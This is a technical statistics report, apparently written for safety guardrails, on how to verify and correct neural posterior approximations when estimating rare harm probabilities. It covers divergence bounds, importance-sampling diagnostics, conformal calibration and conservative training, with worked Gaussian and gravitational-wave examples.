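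They ran 386 chains for T steps each, where T is 50 for one parameter and grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. In the Gaussian example, if the chains had converged after T steps, about seven would end above 2.5, while the network predicts an average of half a chain. If seven did, the 95% interval for the harm probability would run from 0.007 to 0.037, which would show that the network's estimate of 0.00135 is too low by at least 0.006.

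In the test on correlated normal distributions, the diagnostic correctly showed that the means were accurate and the variances were not. In the three real-data examples, it required 2% to 28% as many gradient evaluations as fitting the approximation. It compares less favourably with an amortized network, which needs no fitting for a new query. Even with one parameter, running 386 chains of 50 steps takes 19,300 steps to check an answer that the network produced in one pass.

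A lower bound on an underestimate can justify blocking an action but not allowing one. The result may also be zero because the chains stayed near where they started. If the network finds only the low throw, short chains are unlikely to cross to the high one, and the correlation check can still pass because the chains mix well around the low throw.

### What a small divergence allows for a rare harm

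Suppose that one of these methods worked perfectly and gave the operator of the Gaussian network the exact value of KL(q to p), 0.097 nats. The usual way to turn this into a statement about an event is Pinsker's inequality:

|P_p(A) − P_q(A)| ≤ √(KL/2)

The right-hand side is 0.22. Adding it to the network's estimate of 0.00135 gives an upper bound of about 0.22 on the harm probability, thirteen times the exact value of 0.017.

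A sharper inequality uses the fact that sorting all values of θ into "harm" and "no harm" cannot increase the divergence. If a is the network's harm probability and b the exact one, then:

a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL(q to p)

With a = 0.00135 and a divergence of 0.097, b can be at most about 0.10. This is the tightest bound possible from these two numbers alone, because reweighting the network's answer inside and outside the harm region produces a posterior that reaches it. The truncated network from the first section also reaches its bound. It puts the probability of harm at zero and its KL(q to p) is 0.017, so the inequality allows a harm probability of at most 0.017, which is the true value.

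The operator could compute the bound of 0.25 nats from the log-Sobolev inequality, but that bound allows a harm probability of 0.23. Knowing the exact Wasserstein distance, W₁ = 0.165, would not help much either. It is compatible with a harm probability of 0.20, because a small amount of probability just below the threshold needs to move only a short distance to cross it.

Divergences in the other order, from p to q, are better suited to underestimated harms, because they penalize q for giving too little probability to values that the exact posterior considers plausible. The same two-way sorting gives a limit in terms of KL(p to q). Nguyen, Westerhout and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of variational approximations under bounded Kullback–Leibler divergence*, prove a simpler version that holds for every δ > 0:

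P_p(A) ≤ (KL(p to q) + P_q(A) exp(δ)) / δ

In the Gaussian example, KL(p to q) is 0.153, and the best choice of δ, about 3.7, gives a bound of 0.056. The full sorting inequality gives 0.055. For D₂, an inequality in the proofs of Huggins and colleagues uses the network's own harm probability, a. It limits the difference in harm probability to √(a(exp(D₂) − 1)), which shrinks as a shrinks.

The last column of the table shows how small each divergence must be for a network's answer of 0.00135 to certify that the exact probability is at most 1%.

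| Known divergence and inequality | Value in the example | Harm probability it allows | Value needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q to p), Pinsker | 0.097 | 0.22 | 0.00015 |
| KL(q to p), two-way sorting | 0.097 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| KL(p to q), two-way sorting | 0.153 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| D₂(p to q), square root | infinite | 1 | 0.054 |

These requirements are strict because a rare event contributes very little to an overall divergence. If a network assigns zero probability to a harm whose true probability is one in a million, this error alone can add as little as a millionth of a nat to KL(q to p). With a gap of 2.77 nats, the average that Cremer and colleagues measured for images of digits, an event to which the network assigns zero probability could have a true probability of 0.94.

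A useful certificate is still possible when the approximation is very good. The best regression fit in the experiments had an estimated bound of 0.006 on D₂. If that bound is valid, an answer of 0.00135 from such a fit guarantees that the harm probability is at most 0.0042, which is below a guardrail threshold of 1%.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Many theorems about approximate posteriors concern what happens as the number of observations grows without limit. A consistency theorem shows that the approximation eventually concentrates on the true parameter. Nguyen and colleagues prove consistency under the weak conditions that the exact posterior concentrates on the true parameter and KL(q to p) stays below some fixed number, however large.

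A network that halves the correct variance at every sample size satisfies this condition, because its divergence from a normal posterior with the same mean stays at 0.097 nats. But its harm probabilities become less accurate in relative terms as the posterior narrows around a safe value, because a fixed harm threshold then lies more standard deviations away. When the threshold is three standard deviations of the correct posterior from the mean, the network's harm probability is about 120 times too low. At four standard deviations, it is about 4,000 times too low. The theorem still holds because both the correct probability and the network's approach zero.

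Consistency also depends on the approximating family. Plummer (2025), in *From Tail Universality to Bernstein–von Mises*, studies mixtures of many simple distributions, controlled by neural networks. If the exact posterior has heavier tails, in a precise sense, than every available component, then KL(p to q) has a positive minimum however large the networks are. Where the tails match, Plummer proves that the approximation inherits the large-sample behaviour of the exact posterior once the total variation distance between them is small enough. Someone with one query and a finite dataset would still have to find out how large that distance is.

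## Can extra computation at query time correct and verify the answer?

Extra computation can often correct an answer, but it verifies only the parts of the posterior that the extra samples reach. An operator who can evaluate the prior and the likelihood can reweight the network's samples so that their averages approach those of the exact posterior. A wide spread in the weights is some warning that this has failed, and the operator can then pass the query to a slower method. The warning is least reliable for rare harms, because the network may produce no harmful samples to reweight.

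### Reweighting the network's samples

The standard technique is self-normalized importance sampling:

1. Draw n values θ_1, …, θ_n from the network's answer q(θ | x).
2. Give each one the importance weight w_i = p(θ_i) p(x | θ_i) / q(θ_i | x).
3. Estimate the posterior average of any function h as Σ w_i h(θ_i) / Σ w_i.

For the probability of harm, h is 1 when θ is harmful and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is the harmful draws' share of the total weight. Each draw's weight is the self-consistency ratio from an earlier section. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels the unknown p(x), which scales them all equally. If q is positive wherever the exact posterior is, the estimate converges to the exact value as n grows. The method doesn't work for simulators without a usable likelihood.

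In the Gaussian example, the weight is proportional to exp((θ − 1)²), so a draw at the harm threshold of 2.5 counts more than nine times as much as one at the centre, which makes up for the network's thin tails. With 1,000 draws, reweighting moves the estimated variance from 0.25 to near the correct 0.5, with a typical error of about 10%.

### Judging the weights

If a few draws carry most of the weight, the estimate depends on those few. The effective sample size measures this:

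n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size equals n when all n weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Dividing it by n gives the sample efficiency.

The effective sample size depends on the variance of the weights, which may be infinite even though every finite sample gives a finite value. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, therefore examine the largest weights separately. They take the top n/5 or 3√n weights, whichever is fewer (95 out of 1,000), and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. Its shape parameter k describes how slowly the tail falls, and the variance is finite only if k is below 1/2. They then replace the largest weights with the values expected under the fitted curve, which makes the estimate more stable at the price of a small bias. The estimate of k, written k̂, serves as the diagnostic:

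| k̂ | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Raw and smoothed weights both work well |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, but estimates from raw weights become noisier |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but smoothed estimates and their error bars are still useful |
| Above 0.7 | Convergence is impractically slow and the error bars are unreliable |

Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws when they come from the exact posterior. At the convergence rates that Vehtari and colleagues observed, it takes about five times as many when k̂ is 0.5 and ten times as many when k̂ is 0.7. The 0.7 limit on k̂ is too high for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives a newer rule that also requires k̂ to be below 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), where n is the number of draws. This lowers the limit to 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000. Above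 about 2,200 draws, the limit is still 0.7.

### A clean diagnostic and a missed harm

In the Gaussian example, k is exactly 0.5, and a sample of 1,000 draws usually gives a k̂ below the limit and an effective sample size of roughly 660. By both measures, the correction appears to have worked, and it has for the mean and variance.

Reweighting can make the estimate of the harm probability worse. The network puts only 0.00135 of its probability above 2.5, so the chance that none of the 1,000 draws lands there is (1 − 0.00135)^1000, or about 26%. The reweighted estimate is then zero, which is further from the truth than the network's original answer. The usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, because none of the draws shows harm. The effective sample size tends to be higher in these runs, at roughly 720, because some of the largest weights are missing. Smoothing can't help, because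 it changes the weights of the draws but not their positions.

A single harmful draw typically adds about 0.009 to the estimate, so a run with only one will often fall below a guardrail threshold of 1%. Overall, the estimate would be below 1% in about 46% of runs, although the exact probability is 1.7%.

Vehtari and colleagues also recommend computing k̂ for the function of interest, h. If h can be zero, they multiply each draw's weight by √(1 + h²), with h evaluated at that draw, before fitting the tail. If no draw is harmful, h is zero for every draw and this k̂ equals the general one.

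A network whose posterior is too wide is much easier to correct. If it returned N(1, 1), no weight would exceed 1.42 times the average, and about 67 of the 1,000 draws would be harmful. The reweighted estimate would be 0.017, with a standard error of about 0.0024. Overconfidence is worse for a guardrail because it lowers the estimated risk and also removes the draws needed to correct it.

### How many draws a correction needs

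Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that an accurate estimate takes about exp(KL(p to q)) draws from the proposal q, where p is the exact posterior. Far more draws than that are enough, and far fewer are not, provided that the logarithm of the weight does not vary too much under p. The result holds with or without self-normalization. It explains how weights with infinite variance can still give useful estimates. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error is moderate.

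In the Gaussian example, KL(p to q) is 0.153 nats, so the required number of draws is of order one. But that number grows exponentially as errors accumulate across parameters. With 100 independent parameters, each with half the correct variance, the divergence would be 15.3 nats and the correction would need about 4.6 million draws. A divergence of 52 nats would require more than 10²² draws. Cremer and colleagues measured a gap of that size for colour photographs, although they measured KL(q to p).

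Estimating the probability of a rare event with small relative error takes more draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number needed depends on the divergence from the posterior restricted to that event to q. For θ above 2.5, this divergence is 6.9 nats, which corresponds to about 960 draws, so 1,000 is barely enough. Drawing from the exact posterior would lower the number to 59, the reciprocal of the harm probability.

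The condition about the logarithm of the weight matters when the network nearly misses a peak. For the thrown-ball network that gives the high throw a probability of one in a million, the overall divergence is 6.2 nats. The rule then gives 500 draws, far too few to include a high throw. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule with an exact condition. It uses the ratio of two densities, the exact posterior restricted to the event and q, at a value drawn from that restricted posterior. The estimate converges in relative terms if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with the number of draws, n. For the high throw the ratio is one million, so the operator needs well over a million draws.

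An operator can't compute any of these thresholds without knowing the exact posterior, and estimating them from the draws is circular. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common convergence check, which waits until the estimated variance is small, will very probably pass by some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. That size is extremely large in the proof, but the check also failed in a simple example. When they reweighted tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the estimated error stayed small throughout a run of up to a million draws, even where the actual error was large. They think self-normalized diagnostics might fail in the same way but haven't proved it.

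They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and accepting the estimate when that average is below about 1%. But they also construct a case where this check fails because half the posterior sits on one point that the sampler rarely visits.

### Sampling the harm region on purpose

The operator does know the probability the network assigns to harm, and can use it to choose n. In the Gaussian example, about 7,400 draws would be needed to expect ten harmful ones. If the network's probability were one in a billion, the same rule would require ten billion draws.

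A better option is to deliberately draw some values from the harm region. Chatterjee and Diaconis credit Hesterberg with the idea of sampling from a mixture that has one component concentrated where h is large. In the Gaussian example, the operator could take 500 draws from the network and 500 from the part of the prior above 2.5, then divide by the mixture's density when computing the weights. The typical error in the harm probability would then be about 0.001.

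This works easily with one parameter and a harm region that is simple to describe. With many parameters, most of the harmful values drawn from the prior would be incompatible with the data and get almost no weight. The operator would have to search for harmful values that also fit the observation, and Xu's result on missed peaks rules out a general guarantee that such a search has found them all.

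### Gravitational waves

The most extensive scientific test is from gravitational-wave astronomy, where the likelihood is available but standard samplers are slow. Dax, Green and colleagues reweighted the output of DINGO, an amortized network that infers 15 parameters of a merging pair of black holes (*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, 2022). They analyzed 42 observed events with two waveform models, using 100,000 draws per event.

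The median sample efficiency was 10.9% with the faster waveform model and 4.4% with the slower one, or about 10,900 and 4,400 effective draws. An analysis took under an hour with the faster model and about ten hours with the slower one, for which standard samplers would need months. For an event where the network's first answer was noticeably off, the largest discrepancy between any parameter's distribution and the one from a long MCMC run was 0.053 nats. Reweighting reduced it to 0.0022 nats, close to the 0.002 below which researchers in the field treat two posteriors as indistinguishable.

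Low efficiency flagged several failures. One event, which had a noise artefact and may not fit either waveform model, had efficiencies of 0.1% and 0.4%. A burst of detector noise containing no signal had an efficiency of about 0.001%. The researchers also constructed data for which a simpler version of the network returned almost the same posterior as for a real event. The efficiency was 0.006% on the constructed data, compared with 1.48% on the real event.

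A low efficiency can be less serious than it looks, because efficiency reflects errors in all 15 parameters together and can be very low even when the distribution of each parameter on its own is accurate. Errors that go undetected are more worrying. Dax and colleagues report that the network's tails are occasionally too light, and that a small sample may then miss them and underestimate both p(x) and the error in that estimate. They recommend plotting the estimate of p(x) against the number of draws, since a sudden jump reveals a region that earlier draws missed. The plot can't reveal such a region until a draw lands in it.

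They also argue that DINGO will not miss secondary peaks, because its training loss becomes infinite if the network gives zero density to a region where the posterior has mass. This makes complete omissions unlikely, and the network's errors tend to make its posteriors too broad. But the argument excludes only a density of exactly zero. The network could still give such a region a density close to zero, as in the thrown-ball example, where 1,000 draws would almost certainly show an efficiency of 100%.

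Later studies used the same procedure. *Evidence for eccentricity in the population of binary black holes* (2024) used it to look for non-circular orbits. Training took about a week, and each event then took about an hour. *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) applied it to signals distorted by gravitational lensing, and notes that taking more draws can offset a lower efficiency. For planned detectors, *Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources* (2025) enlarged the part of the network that compresses the data and compared the reweighted results with those of a standard sampler.

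### One network for many models

DINGO handles one physical model at a time. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) trains a single network, AFIN, that takes a description of the prior and the likelihood along with the data. AFIN returns a normal approximation in about 15 milliseconds, and reweighting can refine that approximation.

On 18 tasks whose exact posteriors have a formula, reweighting cut the error in the posterior mean from 0.047 to 0.012 and the relative error in the covariance from 0.073 to 0.045. Coverage of the 90% intervals went from 0.92 to 0.89. The tasks have only 168 parameters in total, so that change is about five intervals, and exact posteriors could easily give either figure. In a larger study with 120 simulated tasks, coverage was 0.875 before reweighting and 0.871 after it with 4,096 draws. A large improvement in the mean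 can therefore leave coverage unchanged, and a coverage test would not have detected the improvement here.

The diagnostics varied widely between types of task, even with 500 million draws each:

| Tasks | Parameters | Observations | Average efficiency | Share of tasks with k̂ above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich | 4 | 256 | 95% | 2% |
| Intermediate | 8 | 64 | 84% | 0% |
| Data-scarce | 16 | 1 | 47% | 25% |
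| Mixed likelihoods | 16 | 8 | 32% | 11% |
| Mixed likelihoods | 16 | 32 | 25% | 0% |

A quarter of the data-scarce tasks failed the Pareto check despite an average efficiency of 47%. An operator who monitored only the effective sample size would have missed these failures. The tasks with the lowest efficiency had no flagged cases. Ko and Domke add that neither diagnostic guarantees that the weights have finite variance.

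Reweighting can also make an answer worse. AFIN was trained on models with up to 16 parameters. On models with 24 or 32, reweighting 50,000 draws halved the average error in the mean but raised the covariance error from 0.23 to 0.32. The results varied greatly among the six runs. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a widely used form of MCMC, reduced the covariance error to 0.13 but took 308 seconds per task instead of 0.24.

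### Passing difficult queries to a slower sampler

These timings suggest using the fast method by default and the slow one only when a diagnostic fails. Statisticians already do this in leave-one-out cross-validation, where they need the posterior with each observation left out in turn. They approximate all of these posteriors by reweighting a single fitted one. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) describes refitting the model for each observation whose diagnostic, k̂, is above 0.7, and warns that the method loses its reliability and its speed advantage if there are too many such observations.

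The same limit applies to an amortized system. With AFIN's timings, passing 2% of queries to NUTS would raise the average time per query from 0.24 to about 6 seconds. Passing 25%, the share flagged among the data-scarce tasks, would raise it to about 77 seconds. A guardrail that has to answer within a second could not wait for NUTS, so it would have to block every flagged action or fall back on a conservative bound.

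Another form of escalation improves the model's numerical accuracy in steps. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) does this for models built on differential equations. It takes draws using one numerical solver, reweights them towards the posterior under a more accurate solver, and checks whether k̂ stabilizes as the second solver is made more accurate.

A guardrail could sensibly use both k̂ and the number of harmful draws to decide when to escalate a query, either by taking more draws or by calling the slow sampler. A rule that escalates any run with fewer than ten harmful draws would catch every run in the Gaussian example that found none. But if harm is very rare, even a perfect network will produce few harmful draws, so this rule would escalate many of the safest queries. The slow sampler can also be wrong, because MCMC can miss a separate peak,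 as Dax and colleagues point out.

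## Can credible regions be corrected until they cover the truth?

With a finite number of simulated cases, a developer can adjust a network's credible regions so that they are guaranteed to contain the true parameter at the stated rate. Unlike importance weighting, this correction needs no likelihood, and it adds very little computation at query time. However, the guarantee holds only on average over queries. Extending it to a single query requires assumptions about how the network's error varies, and even a region with the right coverage for that query does not give the right probability of a rare harm.

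### Setting the threshold by rank

The standard method is split conformal prediction:

1. Choose a score s(θ, x) that is larger for values of θ that the network considers less plausible, such as 1/q(θ | x).
2. Simulate n calibration cases that played no part in training, and compute the score of the true parameter in each.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold t. For 95% regions, α is 0.05.
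4. For a new observation x, return every θ whose score is at most t.

The proof uses the rank of the new score among all n + 1 scores. If the new case comes from the same prior and simulator as the calibration cases, these scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, which *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) takes as the basis of the approach. The new score is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k was rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

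This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.05, k is 951 and the coverage is 951/1001, or 95.005%. With fewer than 19 cases, k is larger than n and the method has to return the whole parameter space.

The probability is also an average over random choices of calibration cases. For any one set of 1,000 cases, the threshold's actual coverage typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points.

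In the Gaussian example, the network's 95% region at x = 2 runs from 0.02 to 1.98 and holds 83% of the exact posterior. Suppose the network halves the posterior variance at every x. The true parameter is then, on average, √2 times as far from the network's centre as the network predicts, at every query. With many calibration cases, the conformal threshold widens each region by that factor. The region at x = 2 becomes −0.39 to 2.39, which is the exact 95% region. The network assigns this region a probability of 99.4%.

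### When the error varies between queries

The repair works at x = 2 only because the error is the same everywhere. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (Laplante, 2026) proves that, when the cases are independent, split conformal regions have the same coverage at every x, for every α and every n, if and only if the score's distribution is the same at every x. Otherwise, coverage at x differs from average coverage by at most the largest vertical gap between the score's cumulative distribution at x and its cumulative distribution over all queries.

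An earlier section described a network that returns half the correct variance when x is at least 2 and slightly too much variance otherwise. Its 95% regions cover the truth 95% of the time on average, so a correction that scores each θ by its distance from the network's mean, in units of the network's standard deviation, leaves them almost unchanged. Coverage for x ≥ 2 remains 83%. The gap is larger when average coverage is 76%, where coverage for x ≥ 2 is only 58%.

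When x is continuous, no method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage at every x for every distribution of the cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that a method with this guarantee must return regions of infinite expected length at almost every x. As with the local tests, cases at other values of x do not constrain this one without an assumption about how quickly things change with x, and a method valid for every distribution cannot make that assumption.

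Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage within every group of queries that makes up at least a share δ of the total. Raising the average coverage to 1 − 0.05δ is enough, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate could not exceed 5%. They prove that no method that protects every possible group can do essentially better in expected length. The table shows what this approach would require for the Gaussian example at x = 2, even if the conformal threshold were otherwise perfect.

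| Smallest protected group | Average coverage needed | Fewest calibration cases | Region at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries together | 95% | 19 | −0.39 to 2.39 |
| 10% of queries | 99.5% | 199 | −0.98 to 2.98 |
| 1% of queries | 99.95% | 1,999 | −1.46 to 3.46 |
| 0.01% of queries | 99.9995% | 199,999 | −2.23 to 4.23 |

The impossibility result applies to methods whose only information about the distribution comes from sampled cases. Correct coverage at a single query is possible, since the exact posterior has it by definition, but achieving it requires additional information, such as the likelihood or a limit on how quickly the posterior changes with x.

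Guaranteeing coverage within only some groups is easier. If the developer names a few groups in advance, a separate conformal threshold for each one gives 95% coverage within each group. Barber and colleagues also consider richer collections of groups, such as all balls of similar observations. They show that nearly optimal regions are possible if the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points from which it can pick out every subset, is much smaller than δn/log²(n), where n is the number of calibration cases. For balls in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1. For a signal with 1,024 time points and δ = 0.1, δn/log²(n) reaches the VC dimension of 1,025 only at about 2.2 million calibration cases, ignoring the constants in the theorem.

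### Finding the groups from data

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *CP4SBI*, adapt two local conformal methods to simulation-based posteriors. The first, LoCart, uses a regression tree to choose the groups:

1. Compute the score of the true parameter in every calibration case.
2. Use some of the cases to fit a tree that predicts the score from x. Each leaf of the tree contains observations with similar scores.
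3. Use the remaining cases to compute a separate conformal threshold for each leaf.
4. For a new observation, find its leaf and apply that leaf's threshold.

The rank argument applies within each leaf, so coverage there is at least 1 − α with any finite number of cases. Coverage at each x also approaches 1 − α as the calibration set grows, provided the leaves stay well populated and their score thresholds converge to the correct ones for each x.

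The second procedure, CDF, keeps a single threshold but changes the score. It draws samples from the network's posterior at x and replaces the score of θ with the share of samples whose score is no larger. For an exact posterior, this share is uniformly distributed at every x, which is the condition in Laplante's theorem. Cabezas and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that, for an approximate posterior, coverage at x differs from the threshold by at most √(KL(q to p)/2). For the approximate posterior N(1, 0.25) at x = 2, this bound allows coverage as low as 73% with a threshold of 0.95. An operator could not compute that figure, because it depends on the unknown inference gap.

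The methods differ on the network with offsetting errors. The table gives their coverage on it for x ≥ 2, assuming enough calibration cases to remove chance variation in the thresholds.

| Correction | Coverage for x ≥ 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| CDF | 83% |
| One threshold on 1/q for all queries | 87% |
| LoCart, leaf containing the largest 15% of x values | 92% |
| LoCart, leaf containing exactly x ≥ 2 | 95% |

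CDF fails here because it relies on the network's output to identify which queries have wider posteriors, and that output is wrong. LoCart learns the differences from true parameters, but it needs enough cases in each leaf. Cabezas and colleagues used 2,000 calibration cases in their main experiments and required at least 300 per leaf. With those settings, about 157 cases would have x ≥ 2, too few to form their own leaf. The smallest leaf containing them would start at about x = 1.47, which gives the 92% in the table.

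They tested both procedures on ten benchmark problems with reference posteriors, using 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration. For each test observation, they drew 1,000 values from the reference posterior and counted how many fell inside the 90% region. This directly measures coverage at single observations, although six of the ten problems had only ten such observations. With ordinary neural posterior estimation, the two procedures came closer to 90% than the alternatives on eight problems. On a predator-prey model, one global threshold did better. With a diffusion model, which provides samples but no convenient density, LoCart was among the best methods on seven problems.

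The ranking depended on the total number of simulations. With 2,000, CDF was among the best on nine problems, while LoCart did about as well as a global threshold. With 20,000, CDF and LoCart were each among the best on seven.

The correction enlarged the regions on some problems and shrank them on others. With a budget of 10,000 simulations, LoCart increased the average area from 8.1 to 9.9 on a mixture problem where the network was overconfident. It reduced the area from 0.069 to 0.051 on Two Moons and by more than a third on an epidemic model.

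The finite-sample theorem does not strictly cover these results. It requires separate cases for building the tree and setting the thresholds, but Cabezas and colleagues used all the cases for both because this gave better thresholds and had little effect on average coverage. Even for a fixed tree, the theorem guarantees only average coverage within each leaf. If the network always misses on 15 of a leaf's 300 cases, the leaf can still reach 95% coverage if the regions for the other 285 contain the truth.

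Laplante's own method, PIT-CP, uses data to estimate the distribution of the score at each x. This is easier than estimating a whole posterior because the score is a single number. PIT-CP could in principle detect the fault at x ≥ 2 that CDF does not detect, but its accuracy at a given x still depends on how well the estimated score distribution fits there.

### The price of repairing a bad network

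A conformal guarantee holds for any network, even a useless one, so the size of the regions becomes the measure of quality. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) uses region size to choose between networks. Its procedure, CANVI, computes a conformal threshold on 1/q for each candidate and keeps the network with the smallest average region. It then computes a new threshold on fresh calibration cases, because choosing a network using the first set breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee depends on.

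They trained networks with three losses on a two-parameter model of a fluctuating time series and on an eleven-parameter simulator of galaxy spectra. The coverage figures below are for nominal 95% regions. FAVI is the loss used in neural posterior estimation, and IWBO is a tighter version of the ELBO.

| Problem and training loss | Coverage before | Coverage after | Average size after |
|---|---|---|---|
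| Time series, ELBO | 4% | 95% | 1.3 |
| Time series, IWBO | 41% | 95% | 1.4 |
| Time series, FAVI | 93% | 95% | 0.75 |
| Galaxies, ELBO | 68% | 95% | infinite |
| Galaxies, IWBO | 92% | 95% | 1.4 billion |
| Galaxies, FAVI | 95% | 95% | 5.4 million |

In the first row, the correction raises coverage from 4% to 95%. But on the galaxy problem, Patel and colleagues found the corrected ELBO and IWBO regions too large to be informative. The ELBO network was so overconfident that its density threshold was zero to machine precision, so the region included every parameter value.

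A single density threshold can also give the wrong coverage at individual x, even when the posterior is exact. Patel and colleagues state that their score recovers the correct region at every x when the network is exact. This fails when posterior widths vary, because the distribution of a density score generally depends on x, as Laplante points out. If half of all queries had normal posteriors ten times as wide as the others, an exact network with one density threshold would have 91% coverage on the wide posteriors and 99% on the narrow ones. The CDF score avoids this problem.

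### Rescaling the posterior itself

Conformal methods return a region, but many users want a corrected distribution. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) stretches the approximate posterior around its mean by a factor learned from simulated cases. One version searches for the factor that gives intervals their nominal coverage. Another computes z = (θ* − μ)/σ for each case, where μ and σ are the approximate posterior's mean and standard deviation, and uses the standard deviation of the z values as the factor.

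They tried both on the same model as the Gaussian example, after deliberately making the posterior's standard deviation three times too small. The z-score version gave a factor of 3.08, and the search gave factors between 2.98 and 3.17, depending on the level. In this report's example, the factor would be √2, which turns N(1, 0.25) into the exact N(1, 0.5) and also corrects the harm probability. For the network with offsetting errors, the factor would be 0.997, so nothing would improve.

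The factor can also compensate for errors other than width. On the eight-schools model, a fast variational method gave posteriors about half as wide as the accurate ones. A factor of about 2 would have corrected the width, but the factor needed to restore average coverage was about 2.5 because the approximate means also varied around the correct ones. The widened posteriors have the right coverage on average, but each one is too wide and still has the wrong centre.

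Cai and colleagues show that learning the factor near the observation of interest, by drawing the simulated parameters from the posterior instead of the prior, can damage even an exact answer. If the exact posterior at x = 2 is N(1, 0.5), the method with both a shift and a stretch would return N(1.5, 0.375), which is displaced and too narrow. This happens because the parameters come from around 1 while the inference step correctly pulls its answers towards the prior mean of 0, and the method adjusts for that pull as if it were a bias. Posterior SBC avoids the problem by also using the posterior as the prior in the inference step.

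### Training for caution

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, start from a classifier d̂(θ, x) that learns to distinguish genuine simulated pairs from pairs in which θ and x are independent. The best possible classifier is:

d(θ, x) = p(θ, x) / (p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x))

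The ratio d/(1 − d) equals p(x | θ)/p(x), and multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior. The researchers call a classifier balanced if its average output on genuine pairs plus its average output on independent pairs equals 1. They add a penalty to the training loss equal to 100 times the squared deviation from this condition.

Under balance, (p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)) d̂(θ, x) integrates to 1 and is therefore a probability density. The KL divergence from the distribution of genuine pairs to this density cannot be negative, so d/d̂ averages at least 1 over genuine pairs. In that average sense, the classifier is less confident than the best one when a pair is genuine. A similar inequality holds for independent pairs. The best classifier is itself balanced, so the penalty does not prevent training from reaching the exact posterior.

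Both inequalities hold on average over all pairs, and Delaunoy and colleagues say that neither holds for every θ and x. In their experiments, balanced estimators were conservative (average coverage was at least nominal at all levels) on every benchmark and at every budget from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. A follow-up, *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023), extends the penalty to any method that provides a posterior density, including neural posterior estimation, and reports that the balanced versions tend to be conservative. Patel and colleagues object that the penalty's strength must be chosen without knowing the exact posterior, and that the result has no coverage guarantee.

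Bayesian neural networks widen the posterior in a different way. They average the posteriors produced by plausible settings of their weights, and the average is wider when those posteriors differ. The result depends on the prior over weights. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that with the usual normal priors, the averaged posterior was miscalibrated even before training.

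They therefore first design a prior over functions, a Gaussian process whose mean at every (θ, x) is the simulator's prior density p(θ). Averaging over this process gives exactly p(θ), so the average coverage is correct before training. They then tune the distribution of the network's weights so that the network's outputs resemble this process. On the SLCP problem, the tuned prior was almost perfectly calibrated. This helps explain the good average coverage with about ten simulations described earlier, since so few simulations are unlikely to move the network far from the prior.

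Making credible regions more conservative makes them less precise. Delaunoy notes that methods designed to be conservative may need orders of magnitude more simulations to reach the predictive power of ordinary methods, and are still not strictly guaranteed to be conservative.

A more serious problem for a guardrail is that a posterior with conservative regions can still underestimate the probability of harm. Delaunoy and colleagues argue that balancing produces posteriors between the prior and the exact answer. If the data make harm more likely, such a posterior underestimates its probability. In the Gaussian example, an equal mixture of the prior and the exact posterior would give a harm probability of 0.012 instead of 0.017 at x = 2, and 0.12 instead of 0.24 at x = 4, although its 95% regions would contain the truth more than 95% of the time.

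### From a region to a probability of harm

A region's coverage limits the total probability outside it but does not show where that probability lies. Suppose the corrected region from −0.39 to 2.39 holds 95% of the exact posterior at x = 2. All, some or none of the other 5% could lie above the harm threshold of 2.5. The region therefore shows only that the harm probability is at most 5%, and it does not correct the network's own estimate of 0.00135.

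To support a 1% limit, the operator needs a 99% region that contains no harmful values, and a one-sided region is the most efficient choice. At x = 2, the exact posterior's one-sided 99% region extends to 2.64, past the harm threshold of 2.5, so the guardrail would correctly block the action. But this requires 99% coverage at that query. If the operator has only average coverage and wants at most 1% of queries to have a miss probability above 1%, the average coverage must be 99.99%. In the Gaussian example, a guardrail that allows an action only when a one-sided 99.99% region lies entirely below 2.5 would allow it for 43% of queries, although the exact harm probability is at most 1% for 89% of all queries.

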